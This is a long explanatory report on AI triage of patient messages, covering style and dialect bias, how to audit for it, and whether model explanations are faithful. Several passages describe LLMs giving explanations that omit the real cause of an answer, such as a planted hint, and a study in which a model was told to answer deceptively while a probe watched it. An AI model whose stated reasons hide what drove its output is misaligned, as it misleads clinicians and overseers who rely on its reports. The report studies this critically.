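| DeepSeek-R1 32B | 73.2% | 61.2% | 61.4% |
| MedGemma 27B | 69.5% | 64.2% | 67.9% |

The physicians lost 5 points under the colorful rewrite, partly because of how they were scored. On the original texts, each physician's own vote counted toward the majority that set the right answer, which raised their scores. On the rewrites, different physicians had to match a majority they had not been part of. GPT-4o lost twice as much as the physicians and Qwen nearly three times as much, while Llama and MedGemma lost about the same.

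The models already recommended unnecessary care more often than the physicians did, and rewriting the messages often made this worse. But rewriting could also make the models miss needed care. One cancer patient had had difficulty and pain swallowing for a week and asked whether the treatment was causing it. The uncertain version added only "some" before "difficulty" and "likely" before "a side effect". Physicians said both versions called for a visit and further resources, but after the rewrite, four of the five models recommended neither a visit nor further resources.

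A rewrite might change the medical meaning by accident, so Gourabathina and colleagues repeated the analysis on cases where the physicians' majority answer was the same before and after. Averaged over the tone and gender rewrites, the physicians' accuracy rose by 0.8 points, while GPT-4o's fell by 3.6, Qwen's by 13.0 and DeepSeek's by 14.2. Some changes in tone had larger effects on their own, and GPT-4o's accuracy on whether someone should see the patient fell from 96.0% to 86.6% when hedges were the only change.

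The check makes it less likely that altered medical facts explain the models' losses. It is weak evidence of how steady physicians are, though, because the researchers kept only the cases in which the physicians' majority had stayed steady. The table is fairer evidence on physicians, who lost between 3 and 5 points there.

An earlier study, *The MedPerturb Dataset* (Gourabathina, Hao and colleagues, 2025), found the same difference between people and models. It compared GPT-4 and three other LLMs with 36 medical students on 800 versions of clinical cases. Style rewrites changed the models' recommendations more than the students'. Its rewrites were cruder, with expressions such as "wow" and "woah", and the students agreed with each other only modestly.

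All of these models are old. A newer test, *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* (2026), uses Gemini 3.5 Flash, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-5.4-mini, but it varies the patient's circumstances and keeps the description of the symptoms identical, so it doesn't measure the effect of tone. The yes-or-no format may also make models look worse than they would in use. In *Evaluation format, not only model capability, shapes measured triage failure* (2026), five models from early 2026 triaged 70.1% of cases correctly in natural answers and 63.6% in a forced format. The old results are a good reason for a clinic to test its own model for sensitivity to tone, but they don't show how large the effect will be.

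### Could tone be evidence?

Doctors learn about a patient's condition partly from how the patient sounds. A patient who writes "something is really, really wrong" may be describing the sense of doom that sometimes comes with a heart attack. One who hedges may have a vague symptom or may be playing down a serious one. If so, a model that responds to "really" is interpreting the message correctly, and a test that penalizes this is unfair.

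Gourabathina and colleagues reply that they test whether models change their recommendations when physicians do not, which doesn't require the rewrites to be strictly irrelevant. If the extra word had carried useful information, the physicians should have reacted to it too.

This answer is good but limited, because a yes-or-no question can miss differences in how a physician reacts to the two versions. A physician might say that both call for a visit and still want to see one patient tomorrow and the other next week. The researchers acknowledge that an unchanged answer doesn't prove that two versions are clinically equivalent.

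The rewrites also remove any link between tone and illness. GPT-4o added "really" to every patient's message, however serious or trivial the condition, while real patients may use the word more when they are sicker. The test can therefore show that a model reacts to tone, but not whether reacting would help with real messages. Some rewrites are in unnatural English, such as one in which a patient's arms "really sometimes hurt" after sneezing, and a model may be reacting to the odd wording.

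Studying real messages with known outcomes would give a better answer. A clinic could group messages that report the same symptoms and check whether the patients who sounded more alarmed needed more care. For mental health, the small difference in tone in the Mayo Clinic data suggests that removing all information about tone would discard a weak but real signal. Keeping it is fair only if it means the same thing for different groups of patients.

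### The same distress in different words

Frequent use of "I" and "me" is one of the best-known signs of depression in writing. *Key language markers of depression on social media depend on race* (Rai, Stade and colleagues, PNAS, 2024) compared the social media posts of matched groups of Black and White Americans who had reported their symptoms of depression. People with more severe depression used "I" more among White participants, but there was no such link among Black participants.

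The researchers also trained models to predict depression severity from the posts. These models did relatively well on White participants and poorly on Black participants, even when trained only on posts by Black participants. The usual remedy for such a gap is to collect more training data from the group the model serves badly, but matching the training data to the group was not enough here. People post on social media for friends and family, so messages to a doctor might show a different pattern. But a clinic can't assume that a marker found in one group will work in another.

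Dialect may cause a similar problem. *Same Illness, Different Voice* (Singh, Deka and Chennareddy, 2026) cites research in which dialect predicted whether a text was labeled "toxic", and in which dialect alone brought out prejudice in general-purpose language models. A sentiment tool could likewise score a friendly message as hostile because of its dialect.

Clinicians at Mass General Brigham answered short messages with no greeting least, and people writing in a second language may send such messages because every sentence takes effort. The style analysis covered only English-language threads. Separate tests are needed to see how nurses or models treat messages written in Spanish or translated by an app.

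Many people with depression write about tiredness, headaches or a weight on the chest and never mention their mood, which is more common in some cultures than others. A sentiment tool may score such a message as a neutral report of physical symptoms. An LLM can make the opposite error and take a figure of speech literally. Singh and colleagues had an LLM retell 1,000 medical exam questions in three voices: a clinician's, that of someone under financial strain, and one shaped by family, tradition and bodily metaphor. In one case, the patient has "no hallucinations" in the clinical version and reports seeing no "phantoms or spirits" in the culturally framed one. Given the clinical version, 8 of 11 models correctly chose Pick's disease, a form of dementia. Given the other, 8 of 11 chose Lewy body dementia, which typically causes visual hallucinations, although the patient had denied having any.

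Across the 12 models in the study, accuracy was 63.5% for the clinical voice, 54.6% for the financial one and 53.1% for the cultural one. Voice may not be the only cause of these differences. The patients' versions were more than twice as long, and most added details such as a home remedy. About half didn't give the patient's age as a number. In 84 of the financial retellings, the LLM pasted the whole original question after the patient's story, so no fact was missing, yet accuracy on these was still 6.8 points lower than for the clinical voice. Physicians found the cultural retellings the least realistic, and Singh and colleagues don't treat them as depictions of real communities. The models were also small, with 3 to 24 billion parameters, although the larger ones were no less affected.

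### Auditing a system for style bias

The easiest part of an audit is a set of paired rewrites. A clinic could take 300 real messages, remove patients' names, and rewrite each one without the greeting, in a few words, with added hedges, or without punctuation. People who write in a dialect or a second language should write the versions in those styles, because an LLM's imitation may be a caricature. A clinician who can't see the software's decisions then checks that each version contains the same facts as the original.

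Since answers can vary between runs, the clinic also has to run the original messages twice. *Socioeconomic Inference in LLM Medical Triage* allows for this variation by drawing repeated, independent answers to each prompt. Suppose the software changes its decision on 9 of the 300 messages (3%) when the originals are rerun, and on 36 (12%) when someone has removed the greeting and shortened the text. About 9 percentage points of the 12 are then due to style.

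The direction of the changes matters more than their number. Suppose 28 of the 36 messages became less urgent and 8 became more urgent. McNemar's test, which Singh and colleagues also used, checks whether such a split could be luck:

(28 − 8)² ÷ (28 + 8) = 11.1

If style had no consistent effect, a value above 3.84 would occur only about 5% of the time. This software probably moves short messages down the queue.

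Rewrites can't show how often the software misses patients who need help, so the clinic also has to compare sensitivity and false alerts between groups, at least by race, preferred language, education, insurance and age. The reference standard should be a clinician's judgement of urgency or a later outcome, not past replies, which contain the bias the audit is meant to detect.

Overall sensitivity can look fine even when software fails seriously for a small group of patients. In the Mass General Brigham study, White patients sent 83.0% of the threads and Black patients 3.7%, according to HealthDay's *factors identified in disparities of response to patient messages* (2026). Suppose software catches 80% of urgent messages from White patients and 50% from Black patients, and urgent messages are equally common in both groups. Its sensitivity for the two groups combined would still be 78.7%.

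Small groups also need large samples. A sensitivity of 80% estimated from 50 urgent messages in one group has a margin of error of about 11 percentage points either way. If 1% of messages are urgent, finding those 50 means reading about 5,000 of the group's messages. In an inbox like the one at Mass General Brigham, a random sample would need about 135,000 messages to include 5,000 from Black patients, so the clinic should sample small groups at a higher rate.

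If the audit finds a problem, the clinic can try removing style before the software makes its decision. In a model that uses word counts and punctuation as separate inputs, this means deleting those inputs and retraining. An LLM processes style together with content, and telling it to ignore style does little. Singh and colleagues' instruction to disregard the patient's way of speaking closed only 14% of the gap, and did so by lowering accuracy on the clinical voice.

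A two-step method worked better. The model first rewrote the patient's account as a plain clinical summary, then answered from the summary alone. This cut the gap from 9.8 points to 4.7 and raised accuracy on the patients' own versions by 3.9 points. A similar method that put the facts into a fixed form narrowed the gap just as much but was 7.1 points less accurate overall. The gap alone would not distinguish the two methods, so a clinic should also check that accuracy has risen for the patients it was failing and has not merely fallen for everyone else.

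Summaries also lose information. Singh and colleagues told the model to leave out money, work, family pressure and emotion, and it sometimes invented plausible details. Ruth wanted to take half doses because she couldn't afford her tablets until payday. Such a summary would mention her swollen ankles but not her reason for wanting half doses. For a depressed patient, it could remove most of the evidence of depression. Staff may also react to summaries in unexpected ways. In MedPerturb, the medical students recommended care at home over 30% more often when they read AI-written summaries than when they read the original cases. The software should therefore show the patient's own message next to any summary.

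Some remedies don't need AI. The portal could ask every patient the same few questions, such as when the problem started and whether it is getting worse, so that a short message contains as much information as a long one. Tang wants health systems to fix their side of the process and warns against blaming patients for how they write.

The clinic can also test its own triage staff with the paired rewrites. Each nurse would see a mix of long and short messages, with and without greetings, but never two versions of the same message. Because the versions are assigned at random, any difference in how often nurses forward them could be attributed to style, which was not possible with the 3.6 million threads.

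## Explaining why a message was flagged

Paired rewrites can show that software reacts to greetings or hedges across hundreds of messages, but they don't explain the one flag a nurse is looking at. Suppose a patient sends this invented message, and software that screens for depression gives it a score of 0.82 out of 1:

> Sorry to bother you again. I've been so tired since the new tablets and I can't face people at the moment. Could you send my repeat prescription to the Mill Street pharmacy?

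Suppose the software flags a patient's message and displays "can't face people" as the reason, with the label "social withdrawal". This explanation could be wrong about the patient, who may be hiding a rash that appeared after starting the tablets. It could also be wrong about how the software scored the message, since the score may have come mostly from other words.

### What each person needs to know

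The nurse may have a minute to decide whether to ring the patient, and needs to see the words that triggered the flag, the symptom they are supposed to indicate, and how often flags with this score turn out to be right. It also helps to know what information the software lacked. This message mentions neither mood nor sleep, and the patient may not have filled in a PHQ-9 for two years. Kandala, Moharir and Nayak (2025) argue in *From Explainability to Action* that a short summary or simple dashboard often serves clinicians better than a detailed chart of feature scores, which gives them more data to interpret in a 15-minute consultation. Their paper is conceptual and presents no new data.

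The patient needs enough detail to correct a mistake. If the nurse says, "You wrote that you can't face people," the patient can answer, "I meant the rash on my face." The patient couldn't make that correction if the nurse said only, "Our system detected a risk of depression."

Developers and auditors need to know what drives the score, even if it is something superficial such as the length of the message. Auditors also need a record of each flag that includes the software version, the score, the explanation shown on the screen and what the nurse did.

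These needs differ because an explanation can be good in several ways. *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (Sun, 2026) separates plausibility, faithfulness and utility. A plausible explanation is coherent and makes sense to a reader. A faithful one reflects how the model reached its output. A useful one helps people do what they are trying to do, such as decide more accurately.

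"Can't face people" is a plausible reason for a depression flag, but it is a faithful one only if those words raised the score. If the score came mainly from the apology at the start, a faithful explanation would point to the apology. The nurse would find that absurd, but it would be very useful to the developer because it would reveal a flaw in the software.

### Feature rankings

Bhandarkar and colleagues at the Mayo Clinic tried to predict suicide-related events from portal messages. They ranked the features in each of their four models by importance, on a scale up to 100. The features included word stems, tone, length and the share of letters that were capitals.

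| Model | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural network | "know" (100) | "also" (98.6) | Tone (94.6) |
| Random forest | Number of words (100) | Tone (91.5) | Share of capital letters (88.0) |
| Bagged decision trees | Tone (100) | Share of capital letters (93.3) | Number of words (89.5) |
| Extreme gradient boosting | Tone (100) | Share of capital letters (93.3) | Number of words (65.1) |

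Because tone ranks high in every model, the researchers conclude that the overall tone of a message may predict more than individual words do. That may be right, but the agreement between the models is weaker evidence than it looks. The last three models all combine many decision trees, and importance measures for trees tend to favour features with many values, even when those features carry little information. Trees split messages at some value of a feature, so a feature with more values offers more places to split. Tone, length and the share of capitals can take hundreds of values, while the count for most word stems is nearly always zero.

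Capital letters look like an example of this. They made up 4.5% of letters in messages before an event and 4.7% in the others, a difference well within chance, yet all three tree models ranked them among their top three features. They might still matter in combination with other features.

The neural network's top-ranked words have no obvious clinical meaning. "Know" and "also" may be part of some real pattern, but with 556 features and only 672 training messages, some words will correlate with the outcome by chance. The models' AUCs ranged from 0.67 to 0.71, too close for the test set to show which ranking is more reliable.

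The stem "suicid" ranked only fifteenth in the random forest's feature importance. The few messages that contained it all came before an event, but a feature that is nearly always absent can't change many predictions. Importance measures of this kind average over the whole dataset, so they describe the model as a whole rather than its prediction for a single message. But to a nurse reading a message that contains the word "suicidal", that word matters more than any other feature in the ranking.

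The rankings also don't show whether long messages, for example, raise or lower the risk score, so a developer has to go back to the data to find out.

A common way to explain a single message's score is to compute each feature's Shapley value, a measure from game theory that a popular tool called SHAP estimates. A feature's Shapley value is the change in the score when that feature is added, averaged over every order in which the features could be added. Suppose a message contains "tired" and "hopeless". The model's score is 0.10 with neither word, 0.20 with only "tired", 0.40 with only "hopeless" and 0.70 with both.

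value of "hopeless" = [(0.40 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.20)] ÷ 2 = 0.40

value of "tired" = [(0.20 − 0.10) + (0.70 − 0.40)] ÷ 2 = 0.20

The two values add up to 0.60, the difference between the message's score with both words and its score with neither. A nurse could read this to mean that "hopeless" counted twice as much as "tired" in this message.

The method has to replace a missing feature with something, and the choice of replacement can distort the result. In *Faithful Explanations under Missing Modalities in Multimodal Dementia Prognosis*, Kamalov (2026) used complete test results from 307 people with mild memory or thinking problems. Kamalov hid up to four of the costlier tests, filled the gaps in five different ways, and had a model predict who would develop Alzheimer's disease within three years. In the explanations, 12% to 23% of the credit went to tests the model had never seen, rising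 to 28% to 45% when all four were missing.

Software that monitors patients' messages could easily have the same problem, since most patients send nothing in a given quarter. If it fills in an average tone for them, the explanation may list "message tone" as a reason for flagging someone who sent none. In Kamalov's comparison, marking the missing data in the model's input produced the least false credit but didn't eliminate it. A clinic can also show "no messages this quarter" and leave tone out of the list.

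### Quotations from the message

Nurses can check a quotation much faster than a list of numbers. In *PAT*, Zheng, Ding and colleagues (2026) described software that classifies social media users as depressed or not. It scores every post for severity and keeps the 16 highest. It then compares these with the 21 symptoms in the Beck Depression Inventory, another standard questionnaire, and reports the three symptoms with the highest attention weights. Attention weights are numbers inside the model that determine how much each post contributes to the next step of the calculation.

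The researchers took a sample of depressed users and checked by hand whether the reported symptoms appeared in their posts.

| Symptoms checked | Users of Weibo, a Chinese platform | English-language Reddit users |
|---|---|---|
| Highest-ranked symptom | 90.0% | 61.1% |
| Two highest | 89.0% | 57.2% |
| Three highest | 87.3% | 52.6% |

For nearly four in ten Reddit users, the top symptom did not appear in their posts. The Weibo data had far more users to train on, and the part of the software that scores single posts was trained on Weibo posts and their English translations. These differences may explain much of the gap between the Reddit and Weibo results. The paper describes samples of 100 users per dataset, but the three Reddit percentages fit a sample of 90.

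All the users in this check were depressed. A nurse most needs a good explanation for people who aren't, and the researchers offer only a few such cases. For one user without depression, the software gave a high weight to suicide although no post mentioned it. Zheng and colleagues suggest that this is because suicide matters so much in diagnosing depression. If so, the weight reflects depression in general, but a nurse would take it as information about this user. The software wrongly classified another user as depressed, partly because many of the gloomiest posts were quotations from comics and films. Some of that user's own posts described domestic violence and long periods of low mood, so a call might have been worthwhile anyway.

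Requiring a word-for-word quotation for every symptom, as in the Stanford study of visit transcripts, would have exposed the missing suicide posts at once. But a model's quotations also need checking. Prasad and McRoy (2026), in *When PCOS Meets Eating Disorders*, trained three small open LLMs to label Reddit posts that mentioned polycystic ovary syndrome, a hormonal condition, and to quote the evidence for their labels. The models quoted 13 to 15 phrases per post, and 11 or 12 of these could be traced to the text. The most accurate model, Gemma, had the lowest share of traceable quotations, at 77%.

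The tracing also accepted inexact quotations. One model quoted "Gaining weight despite efforts", and the checking program accepted it because the post contained "gaining weight". The model had added "despite efforts", and the label depended on whether the person had tried and failed to lose weight. It is safer for the software to display a quotation only if it matches the message word for word.

Supporting quotations alone give a one-sided explanation. For each of the nine PHQ-9 symptoms, *EDA* (Fu, Shang and colleagues, November 2026), a system for assessing depression from video diaries, collects transcript passages that support the symptom, passages that count against it, and context. It also notes whether a passage is a denial or is about the speaker's present, the speaker's past, another person or the topic in general. It would therefore label "I'm not depressed, but my sister was" as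 a denial and a statement about someone else, while a keyword search would count it as a match.

*DepressionAgent* (2026) uses a similar idea. One prompt asks an LLM to list situational explanations and key uncertainties next to the signs of depression. A second asks it to act as a sceptical psychiatrist who looks for protective evidence and marks unsupported claims. For the message about the pharmacy, the sceptic might point out that new tablets can cause tiredness and that the patient is organising the next prescription.

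Fu and colleagues warn that evidence isn't necessarily correct or relevant just because their system accepts it. They report 91% agreement with human labels, but only for audio and visual cues such as long pauses, not for the text passages. Their final version also omits a stage in which an LLM challenged the audio and visual evidence, because the system classified well without it. A nurse might still have wanted to see those challenges, and a developer who judges each component only by its effect on accuracy could remove the most useful part of the explanation.

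### Testing an explanation by deleting words

A quotation can be exact, relevant and still have little to do with the score. Software often produces a score first and then finds a passage that fits it, and a separate model may do the finding. To test whether the passage mattered, a developer can delete it and score the message again. These are invented results for the pharmacy message:

| Version of the message | Score |
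|---|---|
| Whole message | 0.82 |
| Without "I can't face people at the moment" | 0.79 |
| Without "Sorry to bother you again" | 0.46 |
| Only "I can't face people at the moment" | 0.31 |

Deleting the quoted words lowers the score by 0.03, so the score did not rest mainly on them. On their own, they score below a cut-off of 0.5. Removing the apology lowers the score by 0.36 and would cancel the flag. The software seems to have learned to associate apologising with depression, and to have flagged the message for that poor reason while quoting the sentence about facing people, which would have been a better one.

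The developer should also delete random phrases of similar length to see how much any deletion changes the score. If random deletions lower it by 0.02 on average, a fall of 0.03 from deleting the phrase being tested means little.

The test can miss words that matter. Suppose another patient writes "I'm exhausted. I have no energy for anything." Each sentence may be enough on its own for a high score, so deleting either one might lower the score only from 0.82 to 0.80, while deleting both could lower it to 0.30. A developer who deletes one phrase at a time would conclude that neither mattered, so related phrases should also be deleted together.

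Small changes in a probability near 0 or 1 can also be misleading. A fall from 0.82 to 0.79 lowers the odds by 17%, from 4.6 to 3.8. A fall from 0.99 to 0.98 looks smaller but roughly halves the odds, from 99 to 49. Comparing odds instead of probabilities avoids this problem. Finally, deleting a phrase can leave broken English, which may itself change the model's output. Replacing the phrase with a neutral one, such as "I'm at home at the moment", is often a better test.

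### Reasons the model writes itself

LLMs can explain their answers in fluent prose, which is probably the kind of explanation nurses would most like to read. But a model generates its explanation the same way it generates any other text, so the explanation may not describe how the model reached its answer. *A rubric landscape for evaluating clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026) describes the faithfulness of such reasoning as the clearest gap in how researchers evaluate clinical LLMs.

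Bolla, Deb Purkayastha and Nandi (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Reason*, ran a deletion test on six LLMs with 150 medical exam questions. Each model answered a question and named the clinical concepts behind its answer. They then removed one concept at a time from the question and asked again. Only 23.3% of the named concepts changed the answer when removed, and for symptoms the figure was 19.2%.

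In one question, a newborn has a small jaw, a cleft palate and a heart defect. GPT-4o-mini chose the answer that fits DiGeorge syndrome, a genetic disorder. Removing the facial features, which the model had cited, didn't change its answer, but removing the heart defect did. The model had also cited "DiGeorge syndrome" and "hypoparathyroidism", and the paper counts both as having driven the answer. Neither term appears in the printed case, so it isn't clear what the researchers deleted.

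The 23.3% probably understates how often the cited concepts mattered, because clear cases contain several clues that support the same conclusion. A doctor who recognises heart failure from swollen ankles, breathlessness and sleeping in a chair would still recognise it without the swollen ankles. This could also explain why deletions changed correct answers less often than wrong ones (21% against 40%), which Bolla and colleagues take as a sign of shortcuts.

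When asked the same question ten times, the models gave the same answer in 73% to 96% of runs, depending on the model. If the deletion runs had the same randomness, some answers would have changed regardless of what was removed.

Repeated runs also produced different reasons. Bolla and colleagues measured the overlap between two lists of reasons by dividing the number of concepts they share by the number of different concepts in both. Two lists of five with one concept in common score 1 ÷ 9, or 0.11. Comparing each model with itself gave average scores between 0.03 and 0.14. Pairs of different models agreed on 81% of answers, but the overlap between their reasons was only 0.09. Some of these differences may be only in wording, such as "cleft palate" in one list and "facial abnormalities" in the other. Still, a nurse who reopened a flag and found different reasons would be right to worry,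 so the software should store the first explanation.

Planting a known influence in the prompt gives a clearer test. Afolabi, Afolabi and colleagues (2026) tried this in *Faithful or Just Plausible?* with ChatGPT-5, Claude 4.1 Opus and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all since replaced by newer models. Without the hint, the models answered 86% to 92% of 100 exam questions correctly. When the researchers added a line naming a wrong option as correct, the models chose that option 74% to 85% of the time. ChatGPT and Gemini almost never mentioned the hint in their explanations, while Claude mentioned it in about half of these cases. The researchers counted mentions by searching for certain phrases, so they may have missed subtle ones.

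If a medical assistant forwards a message with the comment "probably just anxious", an LLM may lower the urgency and then write a rationale that cites only the symptoms and leaves out the comment. A clinic can test whether the comment affects the urgency rating by running the same messages with and without it.

Afolabi and colleagues also ran a deletion test, removing the information in each reasoning step from the question. This changed the models' answer for about 10% of the steps. Redundant clues affect that figure too.

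Written reasons may help people predict what a model will do. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) tests this by showing a predictor one patient, the model's assessment and the reasoning behind it, then asking what the assessment would be for a slightly different patient. It found that LLMs' explanations of their own outputs help with such predictions. An explanation can pass this test while leaving out an influence that is the same for both patients, such as a hint or a fixed instruction, so this test complements the one with planted hints.

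A clinic can also ask the LLM for the smallest change to the message that would have removed the flag, then run the LLM on the changed message. If the flag disappears, the explanation was right about at least that change. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) found that larger models were better at this. Adding a rationale to the prompt to guide the edit made the changes smaller and closer to what people would choose, but they altered the model's decision less often. *Beyond Accuracy* (2026) points out that such an explanation shows where the decision boundary lies, while a faithful explanation shows what supports the current answer.

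For most flags, showing patients the boundary between flagged and unflagged messages helps them see which sentence caused a misunderstanding. This is riskier for suicide alerts, because someone who doesn't want help could learn which words to avoid.

Some builders use an LLM to explain another model's scores. Kandala and colleagues propose this for mental health screening, with the LLM drawing on guidelines to turn feature scores into a clinical narrative. Kamalov tested the idea in the dementia study, where LLMs wrote 51,200 reports from tables of Shapley values. Without specific instructions, the open models mentioned missing tests in 48% of cases, compared with 88% when the prompt named the tests. Their statements about whether a missing test would change the prediction were right 27% to 41% of the time. Checking each claim against the prediction model and returning errors to the LLM raised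 this to 69% for the open models and 99.9% for a commercial one.

Even then, 12% to 14% of the open models' claims about the tests patients took got the direction or relative importance wrong. Software can avoid this by inserting the numbers directly into fixed sentences. The result reads less smoothly, but it can't describe a factor that lowered the score as one that raised it.

### Looking inside the model

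In the tests above, a developer changes the text and observes the output. With an open model, the developer can also examine the calculations in between. An LLM divides text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and processes them in a series of layers. After each layer, every token has its own list of numbers, called activations. Gemma 3 4B, a small Google model, has 34 layers and produces 2,560 activations per token after each one.

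A linear probe is a small classifier that reads those activations. The developer takes messages with known labels, such as urgent and not urgent, and finds a weight for each activation so that the weighted sum separates the two groups. Suppose there were only three activations, 2, −1 and 0.5, and training gave them the weights 1.2, 0.4 and −0.6:

sum = (2 × 1.2) + (−1 × 0.4) + (0.5 × −0.6) = 1.7

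probability of "urgent" = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−1.7) = 0.85

If the probe does well on new messages, the activations contain information about urgency. Whether the model uses that information is a separate question.

Single activations are hard to interpret because each helps to represent many unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder rewrites them in terms of a large dictionary of patterns, called features. The Gemma models' autoencoders have 16,384 features. The autoencoder is trained to rebuild the original activations as closely as it can while using only a few features at a time. Researchers name a feature by looking at which texts activate it. A feature that responds to "dialysis", "biopsy" and "chest pain" might be named "medical". In one study, the rebuilt activations had an error of about 14% for the Gemma models and 34% for a Qwen model.

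Researchers can also switch a feature off by subtracting its pattern from the activations and letting the model continue. If the answer changes, the feature affected it. Tiwari, Davis and colleagues (2026) used this method in *Decodability is Not Causality* to compare the features a probe relies on with those a model uses. They gave Gemma 2 9B factual statements, told it to answer deceptively, and trained a probe on its activations. They then ranked the features by how heavily the probe relied on them, and again by how sensitive the model's "True" or "False" answer was to them. Only 12 features were in the top 100 of both rankings.

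Switching off features that appeared on both lists changed between 13% and 27% of the model's answers, depending on how many the researchers switched off. Switching off the same number of features that only the probe relied on changed about 6%, and random features changed 1%. But switching off the probe-only features shifted the probe's reading almost five times as much as switching off the shared ones. Someone watching only the probe would therefore have seen a larger change when the model's answers changed less.

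Tiwari and colleagues studied one older model on true-or-false statements, so their percentages may not apply to triage, but the mistake they describe could easily happen there. A developer might train a probe that detects distress very accurately and display "distress detected" next to each urgent flag, even though the model's urgency ratings were based on message length.

In *Why Are Some Emotions Harder for LLMs?*, Shu, Singh and ElSherief (2026) looked for the features behind emotion labels in seven open models, using 9,870 texts whose writers had reported their own emotions. They found features that were active for each emotion, switched them off, and measured how much the score for that emotion changed. Fear depended on a few strong features, while disgust depended on many weak ones. Disgust features tended to be active alongside anger features, which often outweighed them. Strengthening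 the weak features helped the models recognise the emotions they had been missing.

If a patient with an eating disorder writes that she can't bear to look at herself, the software might label her message "anger". If it then showed that anger features had produced the label, the explanation would be faithful, but the label would still be wrong. A nurse would need to read the patient's sentence to notice the error.

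Triage adds a complication because the model has to turn what it has read into an answer. *Where Do Apparent LLM Clinical Triage Failures Arise?* (Fraile Navarro, Como and colleagues, 2026) examines three small open models on 60 cases. Each case described a patient's symptoms, and one version ended with instructions to choose A, B, C or D, ranging from staying at home to going to the emergency department. For each model, the researchers selected three features that responded strongly to medical text.

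These features were active while the models processed the patient's story. At the last token before the answer, where the model chooses the letter, they were inactive in all 60 cases in every model. A probe for emergencies showed a similar but less extreme pattern. Its AUC was between 0.95 and 1.00 on the story. At the last token before the answer, it was 0.87 for the smaller Gemma model, 0.84 for the larger one and 0.53, close to guessing, for Qwen.

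The study doesn't show that the models ignored the symptoms when they answered. Three medical features are a tiny part of what a model represents, and the models still chose an acceptable answer in 55% to 82% of these cases. The smaller Gemma model clearly had information about urgency at the final token. Another tool, which translates activations into sentences, showed the multiple-choice instructions as the main subject at that token in all 60 cases, with medical content as a secondary one. The patient's story may have influenced the answer in a form that the three features don't detect.

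When the researchers also intervened on features linked to the answer format in the smaller Gemma model, at most 2 of 60 answers changed. They therefore treat features as a way to read a model, not as a way to control it or as a tested clinical monitor. A dashboard light showing "medical features active" would come on for every one of these patients, including those the model sent to the wrong place.

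For now, these methods are suited to developers and auditors, because they require access to the model's activations, which a clinic that uses a company's LLM over the internet usually doesn't have.

### Do explanations improve clinicians' decisions?

Researchers judge such explanations by appropriate reliance, which means accepting correct advice and rejecting wrong advice. In an experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding written explanations to AI advice raised appropriate reliance by 2.1 or 3.8 percentage points, depending on how the advice was presented. When the advice was wrong, people overrode it 40.0% of the time without an explanation and 37.7% with one, a difference that could easily be due to chance. So explanations made people somewhat more willing to follow the AI but no better at spotting its mistakes.

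How much explanations help depends on how often the AI is right. Suppose people accept 70% of correct advice without explanations and 75% with them, and override wrong advice at the rates in the study. If the AI is right in 80 of 100 cases, people make 64 good decisions without explanations and 67.5 with them. If it is right in only 20, they make 46 without explanations and 45 with them, or 47 with them if the small drop in overriding was due to chance. Either way, most of the benefit disappears when most of the advice is wrong, and most types of alerts on patient messages are wrong more often than they are right.

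*Beyond Explainable AI (XAI)* (2026) describes the best-known test with clinicians, in which 457 of them diagnosed patients with acute respiratory failure. Biased AI predictions lowered their accuracy by 9.1 percentage points even with explanations, which were supposed to guard against such bias but did not help the clinicians recognise it. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* (2026) also discusses the study and cites newer research in which training clinicians in AI did not stop them from relying too much on an LLM's diagnostic reasoning.

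Experience may offer some protection against overreliance on AI. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* (2026) describes experiments on skin diagnoses in which explanations, including ones written by LLMs, made lay people more likely to follow the AI blindly, while experienced doctors were better at resisting wrong advice. Patients who read a chatbot's reasons for its advice are lay people too, and they usually have no colleague to ask.

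One remedy is to show the nurse the message alone and ask how urgent it seems before revealing the software's score and quotation. *Co-Defining Transparency for Clinical AI* cites evidence that asking people to think first reduces over-reliance but makes the software less pleasant to use. Doing this for every message would take too long, but doing it for one flag in 20 would give the clinic a steady supply of human judgements to compare with the software's.

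### Readable models and opaque ones

Some models can be explained by showing their calculation. Logistic regression gives each phrase a weight, adds the weights of the phrases in a message to a starting value, and converts the sum into a probability. Suppose a crisis model starts at −4.0, adds 2.5 for "want to end it" and adds 1.2 for "hopeless". A message with both phrases gets −0.3, which is a probability of 0.43. Without "hopeless", it would get −1.5, which is a probability of 0.18. This explanation doesn't need to be tested for faithfulness because it includes everything the model computes.

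Readable models can be good enough when the evidence is explicit. Cerebral's crisis alert, for example, needed only a list of phrases and a simple statistical model. Readable models do worse when meaning depends on context. On the Norwegian survey comments, methods based on word counts were far less accurate than the fine-tuned classifier, so a clinic using them could explain each label, but many of the labels would be wrong.

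A model with simple inputs can still be hard to explain. Bhandarkar and colleagues correctly argue that counting words makes their models easier to explain than most LLMs, but their neural network ranked "know" and "also" above tone, which nobody can explain to a patient.

Zheng and colleagues' software uses a small language model, but its F1 was about the same as GPT-5.4's on two sets of Reddit users (0.64 against 0.63, and 0.67 against 0.66) and much higher on Weibo users (0.87 against 0.71). When GPT-5.4 read only the posts that the smaller model had selected, it improved and beat all the small models on Reddit. Selecting posts also helps a human reviewer, who can read 16 posts but not a user's whole history.

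A clinic has little reason to give up a clearly better opaque model because it is hard to explain, or to trust it because it comes with explanations. *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding* cites an argument by Ghassemi and colleagues that common explanation methods may not justify individual decisions and should not replace rigorous validation. A clinic can compare an opaque model with a readable one on its own messages. If the opaque model finds 80 of 100 urgent messages and the readable one finds 78 with the same number of false alerts, the readable one is probably the better choice. If the readable one finds only 60, catching the 20 extra urgent messages matters more than having a clear explanation.

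A clinic can also split the work between an LLM and a rule that fits on one page. For each message, the LLM fills in the clinic's own short list of triage labels, giving an exact quotation for each label or the answer "not mentioned". The rule then turns the list into a priority. Staff can read the rule, and although they can't see how the LLM chose its answers, a nurse can check those answers against the message in seconds. The list has to cover what matters for triage, because the rule can't use anything that isn't on it.

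For the pharmacy message, the nurse would see "tired since starting new tablets", "avoiding people, reason not given" and "mood and sleep not mentioned". The apology wouldn't appear, and it could affect the priority only by influencing how the LLM filled in the list. The clinic's rule might send the message to a nurse the same day because a new symptom followed a change of medicine. The nurse could then ask what is making it hard to see people, and the patient could mention the rash.

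## Testing and running a system that acts on patient language

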